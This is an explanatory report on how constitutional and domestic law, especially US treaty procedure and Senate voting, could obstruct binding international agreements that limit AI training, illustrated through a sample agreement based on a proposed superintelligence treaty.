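# Constitutional and domestic legal obstacles to binding international AI agreements

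## What a binding AI agreement is and why domestic law matters

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states, or between a state and an international body, that creates obligations under international law. It might limit the training of very large AI models or require governments to tell one another about serious accidents. The Council of Europe's AI convention is an existing example, but more demanding agreements have only been proposed. A non-binding instrument is a written political commitment. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but it does not breach an obligation under international law.

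Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. Their intent can be hard to establish. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only sets out aspirations. The same test applies to the US-China statements of 2026 on AI. International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding written agreement between states, but US constitutional law uses the word more narrowly.

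A government that wants to join a binding agreement has to meet the requirements of its own law as well as reach terms with other governments. Its constitution determines who may commit the country, and its statutes determine whether anyone at home has the power to carry out the commitment, so either can block an agreement that every negotiating government wants.

### From negotiation to entry into force

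The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains most of the international rules on making agreements. Under it, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for their country by virtue of their office. Other negotiators normally need a document known as full powers. The negotiating states adopt the text by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. Signing or initialling the text then usually fixes its wording, after which no state can change it alone.

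Some agreements bind a state as soon as its representative signs. More important ones usually also require ratification, and in that case a signature only expresses willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Even so, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the agreement's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A government that had signed a limit on AI training could hardly sponsor a rush of oversized training runs before ratifying without breaching this duty, but lawyers could dispute less blatant cases.

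The next step is domestic approval. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a plain-language guide to human rights treaties, lists the bodies that may have to decide: parliament, the senate, the crown, the head of state or government, or a combination of these. The list appears in its entry on accession, which allows a state to join a treaty it has not signed and has the same legal effect as ratification.

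In international law, ratification is the formal act towards other states by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts its obligations. A parliament's vote to approve the treaty, which people often call ratification, allows the government to take that step. The government usually completes it by depositing a signed instrument with a depositary, the state or official in charge of the treaty's formalities. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

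Even then, the agreement may not yet apply. It enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no conditions, Article 24 requires every negotiating state to consent first, so one slow legislature could delay an AI agreement for all the others. Negotiators can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply some or all of the text provisionally.

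A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades, as the United States has done with the Vienna Convention. It signed on 24 April 1970, and the Senate has never consented to ratification. The State Department nevertheless regards many of the convention's provisions as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states through long and accepted practice. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) reproduces the department's statement.

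### Two separate questions

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to an agreement to perform it in good faith once it is in force. The article covers what a state owes to other states, but not what the state's own courts and agencies can do.

A state that has ratified an international limit on AI training is obligated to the other parties to stop training runs within its borders that exceed the limit. If a company starts one anyway, an official needs a power in national law to order it to stop, and a court that will uphold the order when the company sues. In some countries the agreement itself can supply that power, while others require a statute. Without that power, the training run may be lawful under national law even though it puts the state in breach of the agreement.

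Domestic law can also depart from an international obligation after a state has accepted it. ASIL's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* points out that Congress has the power under US law to override an existing treaty obligation that binds the United States internationally. Doing so doesn't end the obligation to the other party or remove the consequences of breaking it. In ASIL's example of such consequences, France violated a 1946 air services agreement with the United States, which took counter-measures that an international arbitral tribunal upheld.

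Missing legislation is a common problem and need not reflect bad faith. The United Nations handbook quotes the Secretary-General's Millennium Report of 2000, which found that many countries could not take full part in treaties because they lacked expertise and resources, especially where national legislation was necessary. The problem would probably be worse for an AI agreement, because few legislatures have staff who can draft rules on the number of operations in a training run.

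### Why domestic law is a poor excuse

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not rely on its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. It cannot plead that parliament voted down the necessary statute, or that a court struck the statute down. Without this rule, any state could escape any obligation by changing its own law, and no promise would be worth much to the other side.

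Article 46 provides one narrow exception. A state that consented to a treaty in violation of its own rules on who may conclude treaties can invalidate its consent only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was "manifest", which means objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. Other governments do not have to study the details of a foreign constitution. They can generally rely on the word of a president or foreign minister, whom the convention treats as representing the state. The United States has more than one lawful route to a binding agreement, so a foreign government would often have grounds to assume that the president had chosen a valid one.

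Article 46 is narrower still in two ways that matter for AI. First, its wording covers only rules about competence to conclude treaties. A government that promised to suppress AI research, and then lost in court because its constitution protects free speech, could not rely on the article, since the problem would be the content of the promise rather than the authority of the person who made it. Second, under Article 45, a government that learns its consent was flawed and carries on as though the treaty were valid may no longer invoke Article 46.

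Breaching a binding AI agreement could have serious consequences. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, the others have grounds to suspend performance. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each of them may suspend its own performance towards everyone. This rule fits arms control, and it would fit a joint limit on AI training equally well. If one country breached the limit because it had no working statute to enforce it, its rivals could have a legal reason to resume the training they had agreed to restrict.

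A careful state therefore settles its domestic law before it ratifies. It can pass the necessary statute first, ask the negotiators for different wording, or attach a reservation when it signs or ratifies. A reservation is a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state. The treaty must allow it, and it must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state that discovers a conflict after ratifying has to change its law in a hurry, negotiate a change with the other parties, leave the agreement if it can, or break it. Under Article 17, a state's consent to part of a treaty counts only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

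### The sample agreement

How much trouble domestic law causes depends on what the agreement asks for. A sample agreement makes this concrete. It is open to signature subject to ratification, and each party takes on five duties:

1. to report serious AI incidents to the other parties;
2. to license or ban AI training above a compute threshold, a limit set in the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model;
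3. to keep specified research and model weights unpublished, the weights being the numbers learned in training that make up a trained model;
4. to admit international inspectors to data centres;
5. to accept later changes to the thresholds made by an international technical body.

Duties 2 to 5 draw on a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the draft, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

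The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, which amounts to a licence. Developers were already exceeding these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the authors' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year.

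Governments would have to declare and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, which is much smaller than the term "data centre" suggests. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number to match the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Anyone using a cluster below the limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to evade the ban. Each country would have to accept continuous on-site verification at declared sites and up to 20 challenge inspections a year at suspected ones, with access due within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call.

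The third duty matches the draft only in part. The draft bars parties from sharing prohibited research, and expressly counts publishing and teaching as sharing, but no clause forbids publishing model weights. The draft restricts further large-scale training of models whose weights developers have already released, but does not stop people from using them. The sample agreement adds a ban on releasing weights because such a ban raises a separate free-speech question.

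The fifth duty addresses the problem that fixed computing thresholds go out of date. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a run of roughly 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what once took 10^24. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change thresholds at once where delay poses a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto approval. Formal amendments need only the council's consensus, whereas under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not agreed to it. A country outside the council could find its companies under a new limit that neither its government nor its parliament had approved.

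The first duty, reporting AI incidents, comes from outside the draft, which has no general requirement to report them. It is one of the milder duties, and a state might well be able to perform it under its existing powers.

The draft is a proposal that no government has adopted. Its authors call the numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will is absent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the related book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that they are not well versed in international law. This shows in places. For example, the November draft has no clause on signature, ratification or entry into force. The draft is useful here because it is demanding. An agreement limited to incident reports would raise few difficulties under most constitutions, so difficulties with the sample agreement do not show that every AI agreement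 would face them.

The delay that domestic law causes can also be useful. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that is ready to implement as soon as leaders are willing, and if they are right about the danger, losing a year to a stalled vote could do great harm. But they also concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as the tracking of researchers and the centralisation of AI hardware. Legislatures and courts exist to check powers like these. Whether a particular rule is an obstacle or a safeguard depends partly on how urgent one thinks the danger is, and partly on whether the rule improves the agreement or only delays it.

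### The steps ahead

Between signature and a working obligation, the sample agreement would have to get through the following:

- the choice of a legal form in the United States, and the votes in Congress that go with it;
- a US statute that agencies and courts can enforce, including against conflicting state laws;
- constitutional challenges over free speech and the inspection of private facilities;
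- a change of president, and with it the risk of withdrawal;
- parliamentary approval and implementation in other countries;
- the division of powers between the European Union and its member states;
- constitutional courts' limits on handing decisions to an international body.

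## Choosing the legal form in the United States

A president who wants the United States to join the sample agreement first has to choose its legal form from four main options. Three of these produce a binding agreement with the same status under international law, but US law requires different people to consent to each.

| Form | Source of authority | Who must agree | Speed | What it can carry |
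|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The Constitution's Treaty Clause | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Slow, with no deadline for a vote | The widest range of subjects, though many duties also need a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The powers of Congress, combined with the president's power to negotiate | The president and majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiations | Months if Congress is willing | Much the same range, though scholars dispute this; one law can approve the agreement and carry it out |
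| Sole executive agreement | The president's own constitutional powers | The president | Can take effect on signature | Diplomacy, some military matters and the settlement of claims |
| Non-binding instrument | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | The president, or an agency acting for the president | Immediate | Political promises, which either side can usually drop at once |

The Constitution sets out a procedure for only one form of international agreement, the Article II treaty. The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, published part of a 2026 draft restating US law on the other forms. The draft finds some support for them in Article I, section 10, which forbids US states to make any "Treaty" but lets them enter an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. If the two terms differ in meaning, some international agreements may not need the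 treaty process. Congress was already using an alternative to that process in 1792, when it authorised the Postmaster General to make agreements with foreign postmasters.

The United States has since largely shifted from treaties to executive agreements, the general US name for binding international agreements made outside the treaty process. According to the same draft, the government concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution. Between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so the treaties' share fell from about 69% to under 6%. A federal court gave the current share of executive agreements as about 94%, in an opinion reproduced on law.co.

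A postal convention counts as much as an arms treaty in these figures, so they are weak evidence of how presidents handle the most important commitments. They also don't show that presidents usually act alone. One study of agreements made between 1946 and 1972 found that 88.3% rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2% on treaties, and only 5.5% solely on executive authority.

### What a president can do alone

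A sole executive agreement is the quickest binding form, but its limits are the least certain. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign countries but has not defined the power in much detail. The executive branch reads the power broadly, and has cited Article II of the Constitution as its only authority for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information.

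A limit on AI training would be harder to justify this way, because it would regulate an industry, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. In 1953 a federal appeals court invalidated an executive agreement meant to keep imported potatoes off the US food market, reasoning that the president has no independent power to regulate commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) treats the case with some caution, because the executive branch had also failed to follow a procedure Congress had set for food imports. Still, a president who signed the training limit alone might well bind the country internationally but have no power to stop a company from exceeding it.

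A non-binding instrument avoids the constitutional problem because it commits the parties to less. The closest precedent in industrial policy is the steel arrangement challenged in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1974. Foreign steel producers had pledged to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that the government would not impose mandatory import limits. The court upheld the arrangement because the pledges were voluntary and unenforceable. A dissenting judge objected that the two sides had bargained over specific limits and expected to keep to them, and that the president had thereby managed foreign commerce outside the scheme Congress had enacted.

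A president could try something similar with AI by asking US developers to stay below a threshold while China's government asked Chinese developers to do the same. This approach would be fast, and probably lawful if compliance were truly voluntary. But a company could change its mind and resume training above the threshold the next day.

### Can both houses stand in for two-thirds of the Senate?

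A binding limit would realistically have to be either an Article II treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if every senator attends. A congressional-executive agreement must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives, which doesn't vote on treaties. It needs only an ordinary majority in each, but ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, so the difference in the Senate is smaller than the formal requirements suggest.

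Scholars have long disagreed about whether the two forms are interchangeable. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), argued that they are. They date the modern practice to the 1940s, when memories of the Senate's defeat of the Treaty of Versailles were still strong. In their view, presidents, both houses and the voters came to accept approval by Congress as a full alternative, and this changed the constitutional rule without a formal amendment.

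Laurence Tribe replied in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, also published in 1995, that a change in political habits cannot replace the Constitution's own amendment procedure. In Tribe's view, some agreements are treaties in the constitutional sense and need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If a president could always choose the easier vote, the two-thirds rule would protect very little.

Oona Hathaway's *Treaties' End* (2008) shifted the argument towards policy. Hathaway, now one of the scholars responsible for the American Law Institute's draft, argued that the United States should use congressional-executive agreements for almost everything. These agreements give the House a say. They also make the country's promises more reliable, because Congress can approve an agreement and change domestic law in one statute. That advantage would matter a good deal for AI, because most of the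 sample agreement's duties fall on private companies.

The American Law Institute's position has become more cautious. Its 1987 Restatement, an influential summary of US foreign relations law, described full interchangeability as the prevailing view. The draft in The ALI Adviser says it is "unclear and contested" which agreements must go to the Senate, and that the president and Congress have mostly settled the question between themselves. Courts have been reluctant to intervene. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) sued, arguing that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question.

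A training limit approved by both houses would therefore probably survive a lawsuit over its form. The case for this form is strongest where the agreement resembles commercial regulation, since Congress has express power over commerce, and weaker where it resembles arms control, because the Senate has traditionally defended its role there.

### Approval in advance and reliance on existing law

Congress can also commit itself to a voting procedure before negotiations finish. The best-developed model is trade promotion authority, a series of statutes that set objectives for trade negotiations. If the executive branch met certain requirements, both houses had to accept or reject the resulting bill without amendments or a filibuster. The same bill approved the agreement and put it into domestic law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States entered into 16 free trade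 agreements between 1985 and 2020, and Congress approved 15 of them under this procedure. It approved the other, with Jordan, through an ordinary bill.

The last of these statutes expired in July 2021, so an AI agreement would need a new authorising law. In that law, Congress might set the lowest training threshold it would accept, name the countries that had to take part and, in return, guarantee a quick yes-or-no vote. Other governments would then know that Congress could not amend the agreement. But the law would first have to pass the Senate, where a filibuster could block it.

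The United States joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury, which limits the use and release of mercury and clearly binds its parties, without a vote on the convention in either house of Congress. The government signed it and deposited its instrument of acceptance on 6 November 2013. The State Department said that existing legislation and regulations already allowed the United States to carry it out. President Obama used a related argument for the Paris Agreement.

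This method is attractive when the Senate is hostile, but its legal basis is uncertain because Congress had passed laws on mercury without ever authorising the convention itself. For AI, the bigger practical problem is that the method cannot go beyond existing law. It might support an agreement to share information that federal agencies already collect, but not a ban on large training runs unless some agency already had the power to impose one.

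### Whether a compute threshold is an arms limit

Arms control has a special statutory rule. Under section 2573(b) of title 22 of the US Code, the executive branch may not take any action under any Act of Congress that would commit the country to cutting or capping its armed forces or armaments to a "militarily significant" degree. The exceptions are action through an Article II treaty and action that Congress authorises by further legislation. A president therefore could not rely on older, general statutes for such a commitment, as the United States did with mercury.

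Because the section refers to action under an Act, a president might claim that it does not cover an agreement based on constitutional power alone. That reading is possible but odd, since it would let a president bypass Congress by citing less legal authority.

Whether the section applies to a compute threshold depends mainly on whose training the threshold covers. A limit on commercial developers does not directly reduce the armed forces, and most AI models are not armaments in the ordinary sense. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by banning any training run above its threshold, including runs by or for the Pentagon. It would stop the armed forces from building systems they might otherwise use in weapons or planning.

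"Militarily significant" would be difficult to apply even then. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained, which is why they limit computation instead. For the same reason, a government lawyer could not easily tell whether a forbidden model would have mattered on a battlefield. It is safer to assume that the section applies to any threshold without a military exception. Adding an exception would probably take the agreement outside the section, but would also make it much less attractive to a rival.

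The section accepts legislation as well as a treaty, and the United States has used legislation before. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. President Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate and the interim agreement on offensive weapons to both houses of Congress. The interim agreement capped launchers for long-range and submarine-launched missiles and the number of modern missile submarines. The State Department letter recommending its submission to both houses explained that the agreement was limited in scope and time, pending a fuller treaty.

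The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. On 30 September, the U.S. Congress (1972) passed a joint resolution authorising the president to accept it, and it entered into force on 3 October for a term of five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. A limit on strategic weapons therefore became binding in a little over four months without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

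It is a good precedent for a short-term AI limit, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. The Senate has also resisted its wider use, declaring in several resolutions approving later arms treaties that it intended to accept militarily significant limits only as treaties. Presidents' doubts about acting without the Senate's consent go back much further. Justia's *Executive Agreements on the Sole Constitutional Authority of the President* recounts that President Monroe limited armaments on the Great Lakes through an exchange of notes in 1817, and nearly a year later asked the Senate whether its consent was necessary. The Senate approved the arrangement by a two-thirds vote.

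### What Congress gets to see

When a president does not submit an international agreement for a vote, Congress depends on the executive branch to report it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement other than an Article II treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. Congress passed the act after a Senate subcommittee discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress.

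Amendments enacted in 2022 and effective from September 2023 extended the act to some non-binding instruments. As the Congressional Research Service explains, an instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The State Department must now report new agreements and qualifying instruments every month, with the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

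The act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This could be a large gap for military AI. Legal scholars learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements, according to *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026).

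Compliance has been poor even where the act applies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after the government concluded it. The department also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time.

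The act calls for a detailed account of the legal authority for each non-binding instrument, but the department used a single blanket statement about the president's power to conduct diplomacy. Binding agreements get more scrutiny because agencies must first consult the State Department under the Circular 175 procedure, which checks that they have the legal authority to proceed. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding and argues that reporting has become worse since the audit period ended.

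Reporting is no substitute for approval, as Nixon argues. Reporting an agreement late does not cancel it. Nixon suggests automatically withholding money for carrying out any agreement reported late, and making more use of waiting periods before new instruments take effect. Either would give Congress some leverage over an AI deal it had not approved, but would also slow routine diplomacy. The courts are also applying some pressure. On 31 August 2026, a federal judge allowed the publisher of Lawfare, a national security law website, to proceed with most of its case against the State Department over late and missing publications.

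### The AI instruments made so far

The United States has used non-binding instruments for its recent AI diplomacy. The clearest example is a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department listed it as non-binding and cited only the president's Article II authority. It appeared on the public list despite its military subject because the exemption from listing depends on whose legal authority the government uses.

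The status of the US-China incident channel is less certain. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The White House announced the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

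The channel is probably a non-binding instrument, although a signed text could change that assessment. Its terms are too vague to suggest a legal duty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The administration's attitude also suggests that the instrument is non-binding. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as warning that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the instrument qualifies under the Case-Zablocki Act and took effect when the White House announced it, the State Department has until late January 2027 to publish it.

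Even less is known about the November 2026 understanding on military decisions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of an agreement on military decisions (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

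An oral agreement can bind states, so the lack of a published text does not prove that an agreement is non-binding. But one side's description of a conversation is weak evidence that both sides meant to create legal obligations if the other side has not given a matching account. Congress also might never receive a text. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive branch to put oral binding agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act has no such explicit requirement for oral non-binding ones.

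### Forms for the five duties

Duty 1, incident reporting, is the one a president could most plausibly accept alone. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear crisis hotline in 1963 by an executive agreement that took effect on signature, and the recent agreements with Italy and Estonia may be a model for protecting any secrets the two sides exchange. An executive agreement works for information the government already has. If the duty requires companies to hand over new information, Congress probably has to act, unless an existing statute is enough.

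Duties 2, 3 and 4 need approval from Congress or the Senate because licensing training runs, keeping research and model weights unpublished, and admitting inspectors to data centres restrict private parties. A congressional-executive agreement seems the best fit, because its approving statute could also create the licensing system and the penalties. An Article II treaty would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if the limits covered military systems, but Congress would probably still have to pass a statute to enforce them. Neither form removes the constitutional limits on what the government may do to speakers and property owners.

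The United States could meet duty 5, accepting later changes to the thresholds, through advance approval. Trade promotion laws let the president adjust some tariffs by proclamation within limits set by Congress, and an AI statute could similarly let the president accept new thresholds within a fixed range. A treaty might also give this approval. The Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on criminal jurisdiction over US forces in Japan partly because the Senate had approved a treaty providing for such agreements and knew that this one was coming. But both precedents leave the decision with the president, while the sample agreement would give it to an international body.

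The president could also divide the commitments among different legal forms, as Nixon did in 1972. An executive agreement could set up incident reporting immediately while Congress considered a training limit lasting a few years. Any permanent ban could come later in a treaty. Other governments would have to accept the risk that the later parts never took effect.

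## Winning two-thirds of the Senate

As an Article II treaty, the sample agreement would need 67 votes in a full Senate, so 34 senators could block it. Outright defeats are rare. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes that the Senate approves most of the treaties presented to it. But presidents and Senate leaders tend to avoid votes they expect to lose, and some treaties have remained pending for decades.

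### From the White House to ratification

The president starts by sending the signed treaty to the Senate, sometimes with proposed conditions. Senators can also press a president to submit an agreement. In the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, recalls that a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the president submitted a particular agreement.

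The treaty then goes to that committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. Unlike a bill, which dies at the end of a two-year Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or agree to return it to the president. If the full Senate doesn't finish considering a reported treaty before a Congress ends, the committee has to report it again in the next one.

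Once the committee has acted, the majority leader largely controls when the Senate takes up the treaty. Senators can propose changes to its text, though they often skip that stage and go straight to the resolution of advice and consent, which records the Senate's approval and any conditions. A simple majority can add a condition. Opponents can filibuster, so supporters may need 60 votes to end debate before the final vote. A treaty with 67 supporters has enough votes to do this, but the process takes some floor time.

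The president can decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate approves it. If the president proceeds, the State Department prepares an instrument of ratification, which contains most or all of the Senate's resolution. For a bilateral treaty, the two governments then exchange their instruments.

### The count from January 2027

The two-thirds rule applies only to senators who are present and voting, so a treaty passes if it gets at least two yes votes for every no vote. If three opponents stay away, supporters need 65 votes instead of 67.

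Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections. Their caucus will hold 56 seats in the new Senate (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), and Republicans will hold 44. The 56 include two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If everyone votes and the whole Democratic caucus supports a treaty, it needs 11 Republican votes to reach the required 67.

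A congressional-executive agreement would need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, seven fewer than a treaty would need, and none for the final vote. It would also have to pass the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). The Senate could lower the 60-vote requirement on its own, but lowering the two-thirds requirement for treaties would take a constitutional amendment.

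This arithmetic holds only if Democrats stay united, which is less certain for an AI agreement than for some earlier treaties. For each Democrat who votes no, supporters need one more Republican vote.

### Why some treaties passed and others failed

Five votes since 1997 give an idea of what it takes to win over enough of the other party.

| Treaty | Date of vote | Yes–no | Yes votes needed | Republicans in favour |
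|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 of 55 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 4 of 54 |
| New START | December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 of 42 |
| Disability convention | December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8 of 47 |
| Kigali Amendment | September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 of 50 |

No Democrat voted against any of these treaties, although one voted "present" on the test ban, so Republicans decided the result each time. In the Senate of 2027, a treaty would need the votes of a quarter of the Republicans. The three successful treaties each won a larger share than that, and the two unsuccessful ones won a smaller share.

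A Republican administration had negotiated and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry supported it, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the US stockpile. Even so, President Clinton's administration had to call off a vote in September 1996 because too few senators supported the convention. Over the following months it negotiated 28 conditions with Republican senators, some of them on inspections. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, whose doubts had helped stop the earlier vote, then endorsed the convention.

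New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deployed. Military leaders supported it, and President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, a priority for many Republicans. The Kigali Amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. US manufacturers backed it, and Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to cut the same chemicals.

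The test ban had far fewer advantages. Many Republicans doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Senate leaders gave less than two weeks' notice of the vote, and when supporters realised they would lose, they could not get it postponed.

The failure of the disability convention is harder to explain by its content. It drew heavily on existing US law, the Obama administration said it required no new legislation, and veterans' groups supported it. Opponents argued that a United Nations committee might interfere with home schooling and other parental decisions. Timing also mattered. Before the debate began, 36 Republican senators, enough to block the convention, had said they would oppose any treaty brought up between the November election and the new Congress.

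Other treaties never reached a floor vote. The committee reported the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea favourably in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has not voted on it. When supporters tried again in 2012, 34 Republicans announced their opposition, and the attempt ended. The convention on discrimination against women, which the United States signed in 1980, has also cleared the committee twice without a floor vote.

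Given this record, the sample agreement looks more like the test ban than the Kigali Amendment. Congress has not yet limited AI training at home, and opponents could plausibly argue that China would conceal large training runs. An international body that could change the thresholds would also attract the sovereignty objections that hurt the disability convention.

But all five votes took place under Democratic presidents. The Senate approved President Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988 and President George W. Bush's nuclear treaty with Russia by 95 to 0 in 2003. Republicans may be more willing to accept limits that their own president has negotiated, so a treaty that President Trump wanted could win 11 Republican votes.

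### What conditions can buy

Senators who are unsure about a treaty can ask for reservations, understandings and declarations. The Senate first gave conditional consent in 1795, when it accepted the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that part of an article on trade with the West Indies be suspended.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains how the three kinds of condition differ. A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty. For example, the Senate approved limits on incendiary weapons but reserved the US right to use them where they would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding states how the United States reads a term. A declaration gives the Senate's view on policy or on the treaty's status in US law. The Senate can also require reports or certifications from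 the president.

For the sample agreement, the Senate might attach an understanding that a "serious AI incident" does not include a routine software fault, or a declaration that Congress expects to continue funding AI research. It might also require the president to certify every year that the government can detect violations. None of these would take much away from the other parties, and they could give hesitant senators something to show their voters.

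A reservation that exempted the Pentagon from the training limit would have far greater drawbacks. Reservations generally work in both directions, so China could claim the same exemption against the United States. The exemption might also be incompatible with the agreement's object and purpose. If a treaty works only when every party applies all of it, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. In a bilateral treaty, the other government has to find the US ratification consistent with its own before the two sides exchange instruments, so it could refuse.

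Changing the text is even more disruptive, because the president can't ratify an amended treaty until the other governments agree to the changes. For this reason, the Senate has mostly proposed text changes to bilateral treaties. The sample agreement's fifth duty, to accept thresholds set by an international technical body, could cause this problem. Senators might insist on voting on every new threshold, which would contradict that duty.

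Conditions also have limits as a bargaining tool. The resolution on the disability convention failed even though it included reservations meant to protect private conduct and the powers of US states. Conditions work best on senators who accept a treaty's aim but worry about particular terms. A president who finds the Senate's conditions unacceptable can only decline to ratify.

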